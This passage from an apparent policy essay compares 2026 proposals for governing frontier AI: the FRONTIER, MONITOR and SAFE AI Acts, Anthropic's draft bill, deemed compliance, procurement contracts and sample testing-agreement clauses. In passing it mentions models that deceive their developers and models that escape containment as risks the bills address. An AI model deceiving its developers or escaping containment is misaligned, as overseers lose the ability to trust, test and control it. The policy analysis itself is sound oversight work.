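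The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to address that conflict of interest. A verifier would need to show its independence from the AI industry to get a licence. It would lose the licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. Even so, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

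A less obvious flaw is that officials could raise the bill's computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but not lower it. As algorithms improve, training a dangerous model could eventually take fewer operations than that, and only Congress could extend the bill to cover it.

#### Who has to prove what

These proposals disagree most about what should happen when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. AISI has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

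The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so uncertainty about a model's risks can keep it off the market. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary has to justify an order, so the same uncertainty favours release. The MONITOR Act's approach will sometimes block a harmless product, while the FRONTIER Act's will sometimes allow a harmful one. A legislator's choice between them depends mostly on how bad the worst outcome could be and whether anyone could undo it.

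Anthropic's draft puts the heaviest burden on the government. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

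Hashim argues that the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and attributes this to Anthropic's bad experiences with the Trump administration. After the June letter, the company's wish for an independent judge is understandable. But a judge can also review an order after it takes effect, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare a petition. The FRONTIER procedure, a short order followed soon by a hearing, seems a better answer to the same worry, though Anthropic's draft has stronger provisions on company security and models that escape containment.

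The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the act became law, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, they would have begun in June 2028.

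A pure backstop could be much shorter than any of these bills. CAISI would send a written request for a model, and the developer would have, say, ten working days to provide it. If the developer did not, the secretary could order access, subject to quick court review, with a daily fine for disobedience. The statute would have to define adequate access to include a version of the model without safeguards, because a company could otherwise avoid an order by handing over an ordinary customer account.

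### Treating an agreement as compliance

A law can also reward companies for signing. Under deemed compliance, a developer that has a testing agreement with a federal body counts as having met other rules, such as a state's safety law. The company deals with one expert tester instead of several state governments, and CAISI gains something to offer in return for access. The EU's code of practice already works a little like this, since signing it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act.

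Unlike the EU's code, however, no American company agreement is public in full. If a CAISI agreement replaced California's SB 53 for the companies that signed it, Californians could not read the terms that applied in place of the law, and the state's attorney general could hardly enforce them. The parties could also weaken the terms without a vote, and CAISI has already renegotiated two agreements without disclosing what changed. If a company later left its agreement, somebody would have to notice before the state's rules could apply again.

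Even two public texts can be hard to judge for equivalence. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the Great American AI Act draft with the California and New York laws. The draft's definition of a reportable safety incident was broader in that it did not require actual harm, but narrower in that it left out models that deceive their developers. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, added deception about a month later. A company and a state could plausibly have disagreed over the company's claim that the original draft was equivalent to state law.

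Under deemed compliance, a company that follows its agreement is treated as complying with state law. This would be defensible if the agreement were public and at least as strict as the state law on every point it replaced. The state would also need the right to enforce the agreement, and the exemption would have to end when the agreement did. Few companies would gain much from such an exemption beyond avoiding duplicate paperwork.

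Congress has considered a blunter method: overriding state laws for every developer, whether or not it has an agreement. The July FRONTIER Act would have done this for state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful overall because it would override so much state law. By December that view had gained support, and Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three leading bills in Congress would displace stronger state laws.

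### Contracts with remedies

A government can also buy access, or make access a condition of buying something else. A cooperative research agreement can already bind an American developer to specified work, but a purchasing contract gives the government more leverage because the company wants the money. The contract could require the supplier to give government testers each new model a set number of days before release, and to report serious incidents within a set time. If the supplier broke either promise, the government could withhold payment, cancel the contract or claim a sum fixed in advance, since a court would struggle to calculate the loss from a test that never took place.

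A government could make participation in an agreement a condition of its contracts without a legislature approving a new power. American practice may already be moving in this direction. Levi and colleagues warn that developers that stay out of the voluntary pre-release review may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. An explicit contract term would be fairer than an unspoken preference, because every bidder could read it and a losing bidder could challenge it.

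To use procurement as leverage, Britain and Australia would have to change their approach, because their memoranda with Google DeepMind and Anthropic rule out giving the companies any advantage in it. These terms guard against favouritism, but they also deprive each government of its best bargaining tool. A rule that applied equally to all suppliers of frontier models would restore that leverage without favouring any company.

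The main limit of using government contracts is that a company can refuse them, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms. They also wouldn't bind a developer that sells nothing to the government, or one that publishes its weights for anyone to download. The Pentagon dispute also shows that a large customer can use its buying power to punish a supplier for unrelated reasons, so access terms should cover only testing.

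Contracts would do little for the public, which is not a party and could not sue. Commercial confidentiality might also hide the terms. A department that depended on a supplier's model might hesitate to cancel the contract over a missed test, because its staff would lose the service.

### A better memorandum

Governments could improve their memoranda without new law or spending. The most useful additions would be a rule for which models the agreement covers, a minimum time for testing, a published summary, and notice before either side stops cooperating. Officials could list current models in an annex and update it every few months, so that the main text would not go out of date.

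The first sample clause deals with access:

> The company will give the institute every model listed in the annex at least 20 working days before any customer or outside partner can use it. The institute will receive one version with safeguards and one without. If the company changes the model during testing, it will explain the changes. If it cannot keep to this clause, it will tell the institute why, in writing, before the release.

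The second deals with what happens afterwards:

> The company will answer each serious finding in writing within ten working days. Within 30 days of the release, the institute will publish the dates of the test, the versions it tested, and how many serious findings the company has fixed and how many it has not. A party that wants to pause or end access will give the other party and the responsible committee of the legislature 60 days' notice and its reasons.

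Neither clause would be enforceable in court, and Anthropic could still have launched Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test. But the clauses would have required it to tell AISI and a parliamentary committee in advance, so MPs, who learned of the launch from the Financial Times, could have questioned ministers beforehand.

Companies would reasonably object that twenty working days is a long time in a market where rivals launch on the same day. A government could reduce this problem by offering every developer the same terms, although it could not make them all sign. A company might also need to withdraw a model from testers immediately after a security breach, which an exception for emergencies would allow.

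Developers might also agree among themselves to wait, but rivals that jointly delay their products risk breaking competition law. A bill from Sen. Adam Schiff and members of both parties would let them coordinate solely to reduce security risks, including by delaying a high-risk model. They could do this through bodies such as CAISI if they gave written notice first (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). The bill would remove a legal obstacle to waiting, though it would not require any company to wait. It would also let one agreement cover several competitors.

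### Practice for a law, or a reason not to pass one

Supporters of agreements often see them as practice for legislation. In their view, testers learn what access they need, companies learn that testing is bearable, and legislators can then copy what worked. The response to the June 2026 executive order fits this account. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Hawley welcomed the order and called for passage of his own bill, which would set mandatory requirements. Brendan Steinhauser of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to make the voluntary reviews mandatory.

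In September Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and said that only legislation could require them everywhere. By December he had introduced the MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

The opposite worry is that a voluntary arrangement removes the pressure for a law. A minister can point to signed agreements, and companies can ask legislators to wait for results. The record supports this worry better than the other. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 meant them to last until regulation arrived, but more than three years later Congress had not passed any. Britain promised legislation but still relies on the memoranda it signed. According to Roll Call, the Trump administration reportedly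 considered mandatory reviews before it settled on voluntary ones.

None of this proves that the agreements caused the delay. President Trump said his worry about the order was that the United States would lose its lead over China, and Congress is slow with AI bills of every kind. As of mid-September, none of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor. Senate leaders were then discussing a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, but they disagreed about who should run the tests and had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

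Incidents seem to have moved legislators more than the success or failure of any agreement. Two House members, one from each party, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee also supported a kill switch by October. Heavy-handed intervention may have a similar effect. Hashim's *Government control of AI has begun* suggested that the White House's one-off decisions about who may use a model could push Congress to act.

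Agreements can still shape what a law says once there are enough votes to pass one, because legislators in a hurry tend to borrow a procedure that is already running. This is another drawback of keeping the American pre-release review secret, since Congress cannot easily copy or correct a framework it has not seen. A government that sincerely regards its agreements as practice for legislation could give them an end date, publish a record of every test and refusal, and commit ministers to tell the legislature before that date whether a law is needed.
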